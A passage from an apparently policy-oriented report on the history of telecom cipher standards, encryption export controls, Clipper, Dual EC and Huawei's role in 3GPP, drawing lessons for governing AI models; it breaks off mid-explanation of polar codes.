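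Makers had to put each model through type approval, in which an official body tested a sample or checked the maker's quality controls. Approved models could connect to the public network. If a phone on sale did not comply, the state had to withdraw or restrict it. The European Commission applied these rules to GSM phones in December 1993, and test bodies had to use the harmonised standards by the start of 1994, according to CORDIS's *Commission Decisions on public pan-European cellular digital mobile communications*.

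Networks were already running by then, so national authorities had agreed on a stopgap. CEPT's *Type Approval Procedures and Free Circulation for GSM Mobile Stations* (1993), a recommendation from the conference of European postal and telecommunications administrations, let makers sell phones that had passed a shorter set of tests if they promised to fix or replace any that later failed the full set. Approval in one country was valid in all the others. Each phone also carried an identity number that began with a code for its approved type, and the network could retrieve this number over the air.

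A maker that departed from the specification would therefore have failed its test, and its phones would probably not have worked anyway. Cihon distinguishes network standards, which enforce themselves, from standards that need an outside enforcer. GSM doesn't quite fit this distinction because it was enforced in both ways.

### What key length means

A GSM phone and its network share a secret key, a string of bits (0s and 1s). A cipher, a procedure for scrambling data, expands this key into a long stream of seemingly random bits and combines the stream with the call. The network uses the same key to unscramble the call.

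If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper can do no better than try every key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Between 40 and 64 bits the ratio is 2⁶⁴ / 2⁴⁰ = 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The table assumes a computer that can try every 40-bit key in one hour:

| Bits | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 14 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 hour |
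| 54 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1,900 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 125 million years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.5 × 10²² years |

Faster computers reduce this protection slowly. Each doubling of speed removes one bit, so at one doubling every 18 to 24 months, a key loses 7.5 to 10 bits of protection in 15 years. A flaw in the cipher can remove much more than that at once. Cryptographers therefore use the term "effective strength" for the number of bits an attacker actually has to search, which may be far below the key length.

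GSM's engineers had first proposed a 128-bit key. Four of them told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten that negotiators from Britain, and possibly other countries, opposed this (The Local, *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones*, 2014). One, Jan Arild Audestad, recalled that the British wanted 48 bits. Another, Thomas Haug, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. West Germany wanted strong encryption to keep East Germany from listening in. Audestad said the compromise was a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero (Computing, *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*). That left 54 effective bits and cut the work of searching for the key by a factor of 1,024.

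These people were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and Computing notes that a desire to sell phones in communist Eastern Europe may also have counted against 128 bits. Still, several people who were present give consistent accounts, which also fit Büthe and Mattli's picture of standard-setting as politics in technical language, except that governments played a large part here.

### An export cipher in every phone

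GSM's designers completed its first cipher, A5/1, in 1988 and 1989 for the European operators in the memorandum. Operators on other continents soon wanted GSM too, but supplying them with A5/1 could have broken national encryption export laws. The signatories therefore ordered a second cipher, A5/2, from SAGE, the group of security experts at the standards institute ETSI. SAGE started work in November 1992 and delivered the cipher in March 1993.

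ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) reprints the operators' policy on who could use which cipher. CoCom appears throughout it:

- Members of CEPT and full members of CoCom could use A5/1.
- Most countries under CoCom's embargo could not have GSM at all, though some might receive it with the encryption permanently disabled.
- Operators everywhere else would use A5/2.

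The policy restricted which ciphers operators could install in their base stations, the fixed radio stations that phones connect to. Future phones, however, were to support A5/1, A5/2 and unencrypted connections so that travellers could use them on any network. Europeans' phones therefore included the export cipher, A5/2, even though their own operators did not need it.

SAGE had to make A5/2 strong enough that a mobile call would be no easier to tap than a landline call, yet acceptable to export authorities. Its members consulted their governments, and six national authorities confirmed that the cipher was suitable. The evaluators reported finding no basis for a practical eavesdropping attack. SAGE kept their full evaluation to itself, and the operators gave the specification only to those who promised confidentiality.

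Ten years later, the Israeli cryptographers Barkan, Biham and Keller broke A5/2 almost completely. Their attack, published in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (2003), let a personal computer work out the key in under a second from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation. Either SAGE's evaluators missed the weakness or they held the cipher to a very low standard. Users could not find out which, because both the design and the evaluation were secret.

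The attack also threatened calls on networks that used stronger ciphers. In GSM, the network doesn't prove its identity to the phone, and the phone uses the same key with whichever cipher the network selects. An attacker posing as the network could exploit the weak cipher, A5/2, to learn a key that also protected calls under a stronger one. An operator could not fix this alone as long as its customers' phones still contained A5/2.

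In 2007, four years after the attack, 3GPP, which by then maintained the GSM specifications, barred A5/2 from new phones. A reader commenting on *The Withdrawal of the A5/2 Encryption Algorithm*, a 2010 blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, attributed the delay to roaming. According to the comment, far more networks had chosen A5/2 than export rules required, and operators would have lost money because phones without it could not roam onto those networks. A blog comment is thin evidence, but the incentive is plausible. Phone makers had adopted the standard so that their phones could connect, and the same need would have made them reluctant to drop A5/2, even though it was the worst part of the standard.

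### GEA-1 and its missing 24 bits

In 1998 SAGE designed another cipher, GEA-1, for GPRS, the service that gave many people their first internet connection on a phone. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage* (1998) lists the requirements. The cipher had to take a 64-bit key, protect data at least about as well as GSM's existing ciphers, and last for at least ten years of continuous use. It also had to be "generally exportable", and as strong as that condition allowed.

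*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) was the first published analysis of the full design from outside the industry. The researchers obtained both ciphers from an anonymous source. GEA-1 loads its key into three internal registers. Two of these together should have about 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the researchers found only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can therefore recover a 64-bit key with roughly the effort of searching 40 bits, which is 16,384 times less than searching GSM's 54 bits.

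To test whether the weakness could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random variants of the two registers, and none lost nearly as much strength. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), one of the researchers compared the odds of it happening by chance to winning the German lottery twice in a row. ETSI did not dispute that the weakness was deliberate. A spokesperson blamed export regulations that "limited the strength of GEA-1", according to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*.

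It is less certain which regulation set the limit. Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of 1998 that let people use and import encryption without authorisation if an attacker could break it in 2⁴⁰ trials. The number matches, but the same decree separately exempted ordinary civilian mobile phones. American rules of the period also favoured 40-bit software for export, so officials outside France knew the figure too.

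A successor, GEA-2, followed about a year later, when governments had relaxed their export rules. The researchers found no deliberate flaw in it, but its effective strength was still only about 45 bits. Breaking it required the attacker to know much more of the transmitted data than breaking its predecessor did.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018 by five makers, and all six still supported it. By then, none of the 100 operators in a survey the paper cites preferred GEA-1. Of these, 58 gave priority to the much stronger GEA-3, four relied on GEA-2 and 38 preferred no encryption. But as with A5/2, a phone that merely supports the weak cipher can expose traffic that a stronger one protected. The researchers consider the danger small today, since most data travels over newer networks and websites add their own encryption.

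The ban failed because a phone with a forbidden cipher works normally. Customers complain at once if a maker leaves out something that networks need, but nobody notices a leftover cipher unless someone tests for it. The Global Certification Forum, an industry body founded in 1999 after years in which operators commonly tested phones themselves, could have done so. It began checking in January 2021 that phones do *not* support GEA-1, after the researchers had reported the problem and more than seven years after the ban.

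### TEA1 and the police radios

TETRA is another ETSI standard from the 1990s, for the radios of police forces, emergency services and some armed forces. Railways, ports, pipelines and electricity grids also use it. It came with four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, all with 80-bit keys. The standard was public, but only radio makers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see the ciphers, as Zetter explains in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*.

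Three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and published the first detailed outside study, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023). They found that TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An attacker therefore has about 281 trillion (2⁴⁸) times fewer keys to try. An ordinary laptop needed about a minute to find the right one, according to Crypto Museum, a Dutch website on the history of encryption.

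The researchers called this a backdoor, a hidden way in, while ETSI played the discovery down. One of the developers, who worked on TEA1 at a Philips subsidiary in 1996 and 1997, told Crypto Museum that export approval had required the reduction and that anyone reading the code could see it. The two descriptions are compatible because only a few people were allowed to read the code, so a railway company buying radios could not see the reduction.

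Some governments apparently knew as well. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) recounts that American diplomats objected to an Italian sale of TETRA radios to Iran in a 2006 cable, later leaked, that described the radios' encryption as "less than 40-bits". Most users didn't learn of this weakness until 2023. Hackaday also reports the researchers' warning that an intruder could send false messages as well as listen, which matters more when the radio link controls a substation. ETSI decided to publish the ciphers only after the Dutch team had reverse-engineered them, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

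### Interception by design

Governments don't need a weak cipher to listen to calls if the operator helps them. GSM encrypts only the radio link, so the operator can hear everything that passes through its network. A weak cipher mainly helps eavesdroppers working without the operator's help, whether spy agencies or criminals.

Governments can obtain access openly by requiring networks to provide it. The US Congress did this in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators with legal authority. Agencies may not dictate a design, and a company that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, much as with harmonised standards in Europe. ETSI wrote specifications for the same purpose, including the interface through which operators hand intercepted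 traffic to the police. Unlike the reduced key in TEA1, these functions were public, so critics could argue about them.

The question reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 1999 through one of the groups writing internet protocols. The IETF's leaders put it to the members, asking whether a refusal would simply pass the work to another standards body and whether the IETF might do it more securely. The debate took four months and thousands of messages, according to a Wired article quoted in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*.

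The members decided against it, and the IETF gave its reasons in May 2000 in RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*. Its standards serve networks in many countries with widely differing interception laws, so it considered bodies that answer to a single jurisdiction better suited to the task. It also argued that wiretapping functions make protocols more complex and therefore less secure.

The worry about a refusal proved correct. Cisco, an American network equipment maker, designed its own system for lawful interception and published it in the IETF's document series. The IETF's leadership attached a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs should be left to vendors. The refusal kept interception out of internet standards, but national laws, which a standards body can't repeal, still required it on the internet.

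### The phone standards against the four tests

The GSM standard had exceptional reach. Every maker that wanted to sell GSM phones had to build in the prescribed ciphers, and West Germany, which had wanted something stronger, got the same 54-bit encryption as everyone else. But operators could leave encryption off, and makers were under pressure to follow the standard because their phones had to connect to networks, a need AI developers don't share.

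Standards writers could be more precise than the officials who rated computers in MTOPS, because they could set the strength of the cipher itself. But they used that control to carry out an imprecise export policy, putting weak encryption into phones everywhere to keep strong encryption from certain countries. The published key lengths were also misleading. GEA-1's 64-bit key provided only 40 bits of security and TEA1's 80-bit key only 32, and buyers couldn't check because the ciphers were secret.

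Enforcement worked well for adding features and badly for removing them. Type approval and the network itself caught phones that lacked a required feature, but all six phones that Beierle and colleagues tested still supported GEA-1 despite the ban. Many rules for AI would also be bans. If a standard forbids a model to help with cyberattacks, a model that breaks the rule still works for its users, so the breach is found only if someone looks for it.

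These standards lasted far longer than the limits on computers. Engineers had overtaken the American export threshold of August 2000 before it took effect. By contrast, GEA-1 was still in phones released twenty years after its design, and TEA1 was still in use after about 26 years. The ciphers also outlasted the rules that had shaped them. CoCom closed in 1994, a year after SAGE delivered A5/2, yet new phones could include that cipher until 2007. Governments eased the limits behind GEA-1 within about a year, but by then the cipher was in the standard.

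## Encryption exports and government-written encryption standards, 1991 to 2015

Phone owners could not replace GSM's weak ciphers, but anyone who could program a personal computer could write strong encryption and give it away. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption by requiring licences to export encryption software and by writing encryption standards that gave its own agencies a way to decrypt data. The licences resembled compute control in that officials decided who could have a powerful technology.

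### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s, American export law listed encryption with weapons such as rocket launchers. Americans could make, import and sell encryption products of any strength at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identifies two purposes for this rule: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials sought only a delay because they accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to intercept communications.

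In 1992 the government and a software trade association agreed that a mass-market program could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used either of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. Officials also set a 512-bit limit on the numbers used in public-key encryption, which programs use to agree on that key. This was weak too, because public-key methods need much longer numbers for the same strength. The State Department set out the conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. Products made only for banking could use encryption of any strength.

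Netscape and Microsoft therefore offered foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit encryption. The limit was also meant to influence what Americans used. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration relied on most companies not wanting to pay for two versions of a product.

### PGP, Bernstein and the printed page

In June 1991, the American software engineer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program that soon spread around the world. His sworn *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* explains that a Senate bill had called for manufacturers to build in government access, and that he wanted people to have the program before strong encryption became illegal. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years over PGP's spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and declined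 to give reasons, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself.

While still under investigation, Philip Zimmermann told Congress that the export controls could not work. In *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993), he said he had written PGP from published research, so others could have done the same and already were. He also described a design by the Ottawa researcher Michael Wiener for a $1 million machine with 57,000 chips. The machine could try every key of DES, the 56-bit federal standard cipher, in seven hours. At that rate, it would try every 40-bit key in about 0.4 seconds, because there are only 1/65,536 as many.

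In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a $55 book. It was printed in a typeface that a scanner could read, so a buyer abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no licence but never got an answer. In another case, the government treated code printed in a book as public but classed a floppy disk containing essentially the same code as a defence article.

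Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court in February 1995. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into short codes of fixed length. Bernstein had written a program, Snuffle, that showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, for his academic paper and for instructions in plain English.

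A district judge found that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution and ruled against the licensing rules. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her judgment by two votes to one (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). It objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds or delay indefinitely, and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

Bernstein's lawsuit probably added to the pressure for change, but it left no binding appeals ruling that code is speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew its opinion in his favor to rehear the case, and that the government loosened the export rules before the rehearing. In 2003 the district judge ruled that Bernstein had no standing to continue.

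### Foreign supply and the rules of 2000

Foreign companies could sell encryption products that US export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers with longer keys than DES, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. An industry group helped fund the survey, and the count doesn't show how many people used the products.

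Other evidence suggests that the controls did hold back the mass market. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. It found that American software still dominated world markets and that export controls may have discouraged American companies from improving its security. They also cite Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Brokat won half of the European internet banking market. Its success showed that buyers could find another supplier, but also that the controls had limited the encryption available in American browsers.

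The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, and it required reports after export and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Ordinary customers abroad could now buy the strong versions. By 2016, people all over the world could buy such products or download them free (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, 2016).

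### Export modes that outlived the rules

The 512-bit limit stayed in use long after the government had dropped it. Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a standard called TLS. Versions from the 1990s included weak "export" modes to comply with American rules, and many servers still supported them in 2015. That year, researchers found two ways to force modern browsers to use these modes, FREAK in the spring and Logjam about two months later.

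Logjam attacks Diffie-Hellman, a method that two computers use to agree on a secret key over a public line. They share a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The server picks *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Both can then calculate *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper would have to recover *a* or *b*, which is impractical if *p* is long enough but practical if *p* is only 512 bits long.

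Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe the attack step by step:

1. A browser asks a server for a normal Diffie-Hellman connection.
2. An attacker between them changes the request to ask for the export mode.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs the reply. The signature does not cover which mode the server has chosen.
4. The attacker relabels the reply as a normal one, and the browser accepts the short prime.
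5. The attacker works out *b*, calculates the key, and can then read or alter the traffic.

The last step was quick because many servers used the same primes. Two primes covered 92 percent of the popular websites that supported the export mode. After a week of calculations for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in a median of 70 seconds. In March 2015 they scanned 539,000 popular secure sites and found the export mode on 8.4 percent of them, or about 45,000.

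FREAK used a similar trick against RSA, another public-key method. FREAK depended on bugs in particular programs, whereas Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015) traces both attacks to the export rules of the 1990s. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. David Adrian later told Threatpost, a security news site, that about 1 percent of servers still supported the Diffie-Hellman export mode.

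The export rules had never targeted Americans, but the weak export modes left in software exposed them to attack along with everyone else. GSM's export cipher had similarly exposed European phone users.

### Clipper and key escrow

In April 1993 the government offered companies strong encryption that they could export freely, provided it came with government access. The scheme was called key escrow, and its main component was the Clipper chip. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how it worked in a telephone:

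1. The two phones agree on a fresh 80-bit session key for the call.
2. The sending chip encrypts the session key with its unit key, a secret key unique to that chip.
3. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that lets the other chip detect errors. It encrypts the whole 128-bit package with a key that all Clipper chips share.
4. The chip sends this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), with the call. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt anything until it has a valid one.
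5. Investigators who tap the line open the LEAF and read the serial number.
6. They give this number to two escrow agencies, each of which holds a share of the unit key. The two shares together produce the unit key, which unlocks the session key and then the call.

Clipper was an early hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a limit on use built into the chip. NIST issued the scheme as a federal standard, FIPS 185, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard*, on 9 February 1994 (Smid, 1994).

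Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around it within months. The NSA had given him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. He noticed that the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could verify only the LEAF's checksum, not whether the LEAF contained the session key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 random LEAFs passes. A user could try random LEAFs on their own chip until one passed, then send that one instead of the real one. The other phone would accept the call, but investigators would find nothing useful in the LEAF.

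The New York Times reported the flaw in Clipper on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its basic objective and stressed that private use was voluntary. But that meant criminals did not need Blaze's trick, because they could use PGP, which was free.

Few others wanted Clipper either. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it, a phone attachment that cost over $1,000. The company had planned to use DES, but the government persuaded it to switch and promised to buy a significant quantity. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found. Software encryption was becoming almost free, while Clipper required special hardware. Buyers also had to trust a secret NSA cipher and a database of keys that spies would want to steal.

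Officials then used the export rules to promote key escrow. From 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength if it included a way to recover keys. For two years, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, on certain conditions. A presidential advisory group reported in 1998 that this policy had damaged trust in American products, because foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American products had a backdoor. Export controls had given key escrow most of its force, and Blaze dates its final defeat to the relaxation of those controls.

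### A standard with a hidden key

The NSA's next known attempt to build its own access into encryption was secret. Encryption programs need unpredictable numbers for their keys, and get them from a generator that expands a small amount of physical randomness into a long series. Some of these numbers are sent openly over the network and others stay secret, so nobody who sees the public ones should be able to predict the rest. The NSA designed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, that let anyone who knew a certain number make this prediction.

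Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point on such a curve by a whole number, but it can't feasibly work backwards from the result to find that number. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and performs two calculations each time:

- Output: *r* = x(*sQ*)
- Next state: *s*′ = x(*sP*)

Here x( ) means the point's horizontal coordinate. Suppose an attacker knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The attacker can reconstruct the point *sQ* from the output *r*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next state. The attacker can then calculate all later outputs. Dual EC discards 16 bits of each output, but guessing them takes at most 65,536 tries. Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could easily have chosen *d* first and set *P* = *dQ*.

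*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how this design got into the standards. Bernstein, who had earlier sued the government, was hardly neutral, but much of the account rests on emails and drafts that NIST had to release. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting in an ISO committee approved a draft standard for random numbers that did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the entire document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included it. ISO published a standard with Dual EC in 2005.

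Büthe and Mattli found that American interests usually do badly in international product standards, so this was an unusual success. The NSA's expertise probably helped. John Kelsey, one of the two people at NIST who wrote the American version, noted in a draft that the mathematics was beyond his competence and asked the NSA, among others, for help. In 2004 he asked a colleague outside NIST where *Q* had come from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating it and had forbidden him to discuss that method publicly.

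NIST published its own standard with Dual EC in June 2006, although researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown that the algorithm's output was measurably biased. The standard let users generate their own points but advised against it. Products needed the NSA's points to get federal certification, so conformity assessment kept the backdoor in certified products.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, warned a cryptography conference that whoever had chosen the points in Dual EC might be able to predict its output. They could not show that anyone knew *d*, the secret number needed to do this. Bruce Schneier publicised the warning, and NIST replied to him that it had no evidence of this either and would keep the algorithm. Academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that.

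They were wrong. In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. Dozens of commercial software libraries turned out to include Dual EC, and the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal to make it the default. The number *d* has never become public, so researchers tested the attack by substituting points for which they knew *d*. They broke connections that used one version of RSA's library in under three seconds, and another in about an hour.

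NIST advised against using Dual EC that September, dropped it from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in June 2015.

Experts suspected Dual EC from 2007 to 2013, but products kept it until leaked documents and press coverage forced its removal. Those years don't support the common lesson from this affair, that a standards body loses its authority once people think its text serves a hidden purpose. After the leaks, suspicion spread to standards with no known fault. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analysed how an attacker might plant a weak elliptic curve in a standard. But people did not abandon NIST, and AES, the cipher it had chosen in 2001 through an open international competition, remained in general use.

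A hidden purpose can therefore discredit a standard and raise doubts about related ones, while an open process limits the damage. This matters for AI because NIST now also tests frontier models and drafts guidance on evaluating them. Foreign developers are more likely to accept that guidance if they can check the reasons for it.

### Encryption software and model weights

People also conclude from these years that governments cannot contain software, which was true from 1991 for anyone determined to have strong encryption. But most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and the export rules kept that encryption weak abroad for much of the 1990s. The government's stated aim was delay, so the controls partly succeeded. The same delay would be worth less against dangerous AI capabilities if the main concern is a few determined users.

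The most important similarity between model weights and encryption software is that a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. Once a developer releases weights for download, no government can recall them. This is a problem for any export control on AI models, such as the one American officials wrote in 2025. But weights also differ from PGP in several ways.

The most visible difference is size. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which at 3,000 characters per page would fill about 670 million pages, far too many to smuggle out as a book. Size is a weaker barrier on a network, because a connection of one gigabit per second can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours. There, a model's size mainly gives a company's security staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

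Secrecy is a bigger difference between encryption and frontier AI. Zimmermann could write PGP from published papers, and so could programmers in dozens of other countries. Published AI papers don't contain the weights of a secret model, so a competitor who wants an equivalent has to train one, which takes thousands of chips that governments can control. Foreign supply undermined the encryption rules within a decade, but the supply of frontier models from abroad depends partly on access to compute.

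PGP ran on any personal computer, while running a copy of a frontier model may take a few dozen specialised chips. Chip controls can therefore still affect someone who has stolen the weights, although a few dozen chips are much easier to get than the thousands needed for training.

American courts might also treat weights differently. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and left open whether the same applied to object code, the version a computer runs. Weights are numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, so they look more like object code. The court later withdrew its opinion, so even the protection for source code is weaker than it first appeared.

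### The encryption policies against the four tests

Of the three measures, the export rules affected the most people who did not choose their own encryption. They restricted American companies and, through them, most of those companies' foreign customers, but not foreign producers or people who downloaded PGP. Almost nobody used Clipper, because buyers could see what it was for and had alternatives. Customers of dozens of software companies used Dual EC without knowing it.

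These measures applied to criminals and banks alike, except where officials exempted banks. Only someone who knew *d* could exploit Dual EC, whereas anyone with enough computing power could break a 40-bit key. It is unclear how much harm strong encryption did. Blaze reports that in 2010, a decade after the controls had loosened, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence in all six. Those figures cover police work, and intelligence agencies may have lost much more.

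Export enforcement worked on companies that needed government approval to sell their products, but it failed against an individual with a free program, whom prosecutors investigated for three years without bringing charges. Certification made companies use the NSA's points in Dual EC, but it was a poor check on quality. Testers certified a version of OpenSSL, a widely used free library, even though its Dual EC generator failed its self-test whenever anyone switched it on.

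The 40-bit export limit was policy for less than eight years, but servers still supported its 512-bit counterpart 23 years after officials set it. Dual EC stayed in NIST's standard for nine years, most of them after the public warning. As with mobile phones, the written standards outlasted the export policy, and in both cases a weakness survived.

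## Huawei between the standards bodies and the chip controls, 2003 to 2023

The American government used both export licences and standards in the encryption disputes, but in the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, rival powers relied on different routes. Huawei became one of the most active companies in the committees that write mobile standards, while the United States restricted the chips the company could buy. The case comes unusually close to a direct comparison of the two routes.

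### WAPI and the Chinese market

China first tried to use its market to impose its own wireless standard. In May 2003 the government issued two security standards for wireless networks, known as WAPI, and announced that they would become compulsory in December, although most of the world used Wi-Fi. According to a case study presented to ANSI, the American standards institute, China moved the deadline to June 2004 but published a list of companies with which foreign manufacturers would have to work. Cromer (2005), in *China’s WAPI Policy*, says there were two dozen of these companies. China justified the rule on security grounds, but Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was any safer than Wi-Fi.

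American companies asked Washington for help. In March 2004 the State and Commerce departments and the US Trade Representative sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers. *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)* (Updegrove, 2006) describes how Secretary of State Colin Powell also intervened personally and China postponed the rule indefinitely.

China then submitted WAPI to ISO to compete with the American security standard for Wi-Fi. In March 2006 ISO's members chose the American standard. Only eight of 25 supported WAPI, according to China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected*. WAPI's promoters accused the Americans of "dirty tricks", and that June a Chinese delegation walked out of an ISO meeting in Prague.

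A large country can make a standard compulsory for companies that sell there, but it can't make other countries adopt it. In this case, even the domestic rule gave way to diplomatic pressure. China also developed its own versions of 3G and 4G technology. Its later policy focused more on shaping international standards from within.

### How influence works in 3GPP

Huawei did much better in 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Companies join through one of seven regional or national bodies, and Huawei has taken part through both Europe's ETSI and its Chinese counterpart. Members submit contributions, which range from small corrections to proposals for major new features, and working groups discuss and revise them until the group reaches consensus. Few technical questions come to a formal vote, according to *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape*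 (2021) by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

This gives the chair of a working group a good deal of power. The chair decides when the group has reached consensus. If it hasn't, the chair can call a vote and word the question. Members elect chairs every two years. In a contested election they vote by secret ballot, and a candidate needs 71 percent to win in the first round. The chair and vice-chairs can't normally come from the same company or region. Chairs must put 3GPP's interests first, although they need a letter of support from a member company to run for the position.

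Companies compete partly for standard-essential patents, which cover technology that every product must use to meet the standard, so every manufacturer needs a licence. Standards bodies usually ask patent owners to promise licences on fair and reasonable terms. An owner who has made that promise can collect royalties but can't simply stop a competitor from making phones.

Huawei ranks high on most measures of activity in standards work. According to PYMNTS (2024), six companies (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) wrote 54 percent of the contributions made to 3GPP between 2016 and October 2023. The leader varies by measure, however. A Strategy Analytics study reported by EU Reporter (2020) found that Huawei led in contributions to 5G, Ericsson in chair positions, and Nokia in the share of its contributions that 3GPP approved.

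Contribution counts are also easy to inflate. The American chip designer Qualcomm (2022) complained that some companies split one contribution into several. Since 2017 the working group on radio transmission has accepted only one contribution from each company per agenda item. Qualcomm competes with Huawei, so it had a reason to play down the figures, but the limit suggests that the problem was real. Patent counts are no more reliable. ITIF found that different analyses named Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia as the leading owner, because analysts disagree about which patents are essential.

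*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) instead examines who attends and who chairs. Huawei had recently become the first company to send more people than any other to all three of 3GPP, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and the IETF. But Western participants remained a clear majority, and Chinese participants made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees. Experience in standards bodies was the best predictor of becoming a chair, and Huawei had hired far more experienced people than its competitors.

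That fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that early, well-organised participation is an advantage in standards committees, and it suggests that influence there builds slowly. But attending meetings and holding chair positions don't show whether a company got the text it wanted, which can be learned only from particular contests.

### Polar codes

The best-known 5G contest was over error correction. Radio noise corrupts some of the bits a phone receives, so the sender adds extra bits that let the phone reconstruct the message. In 2016 3GPP considered three methods: the turbo codes used in 4G, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, and polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had invented more recently.

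Polar codes turn several mediocre channels into a mixture of good and bad ones. Suppose that a channel loses each bit with probability *ε*. To send two bits *u₁* and *u₂*, the sender transmits *u₁* ⊕ *u₂*, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ, followed by *u₂* itself. The receiver recovers them in order:

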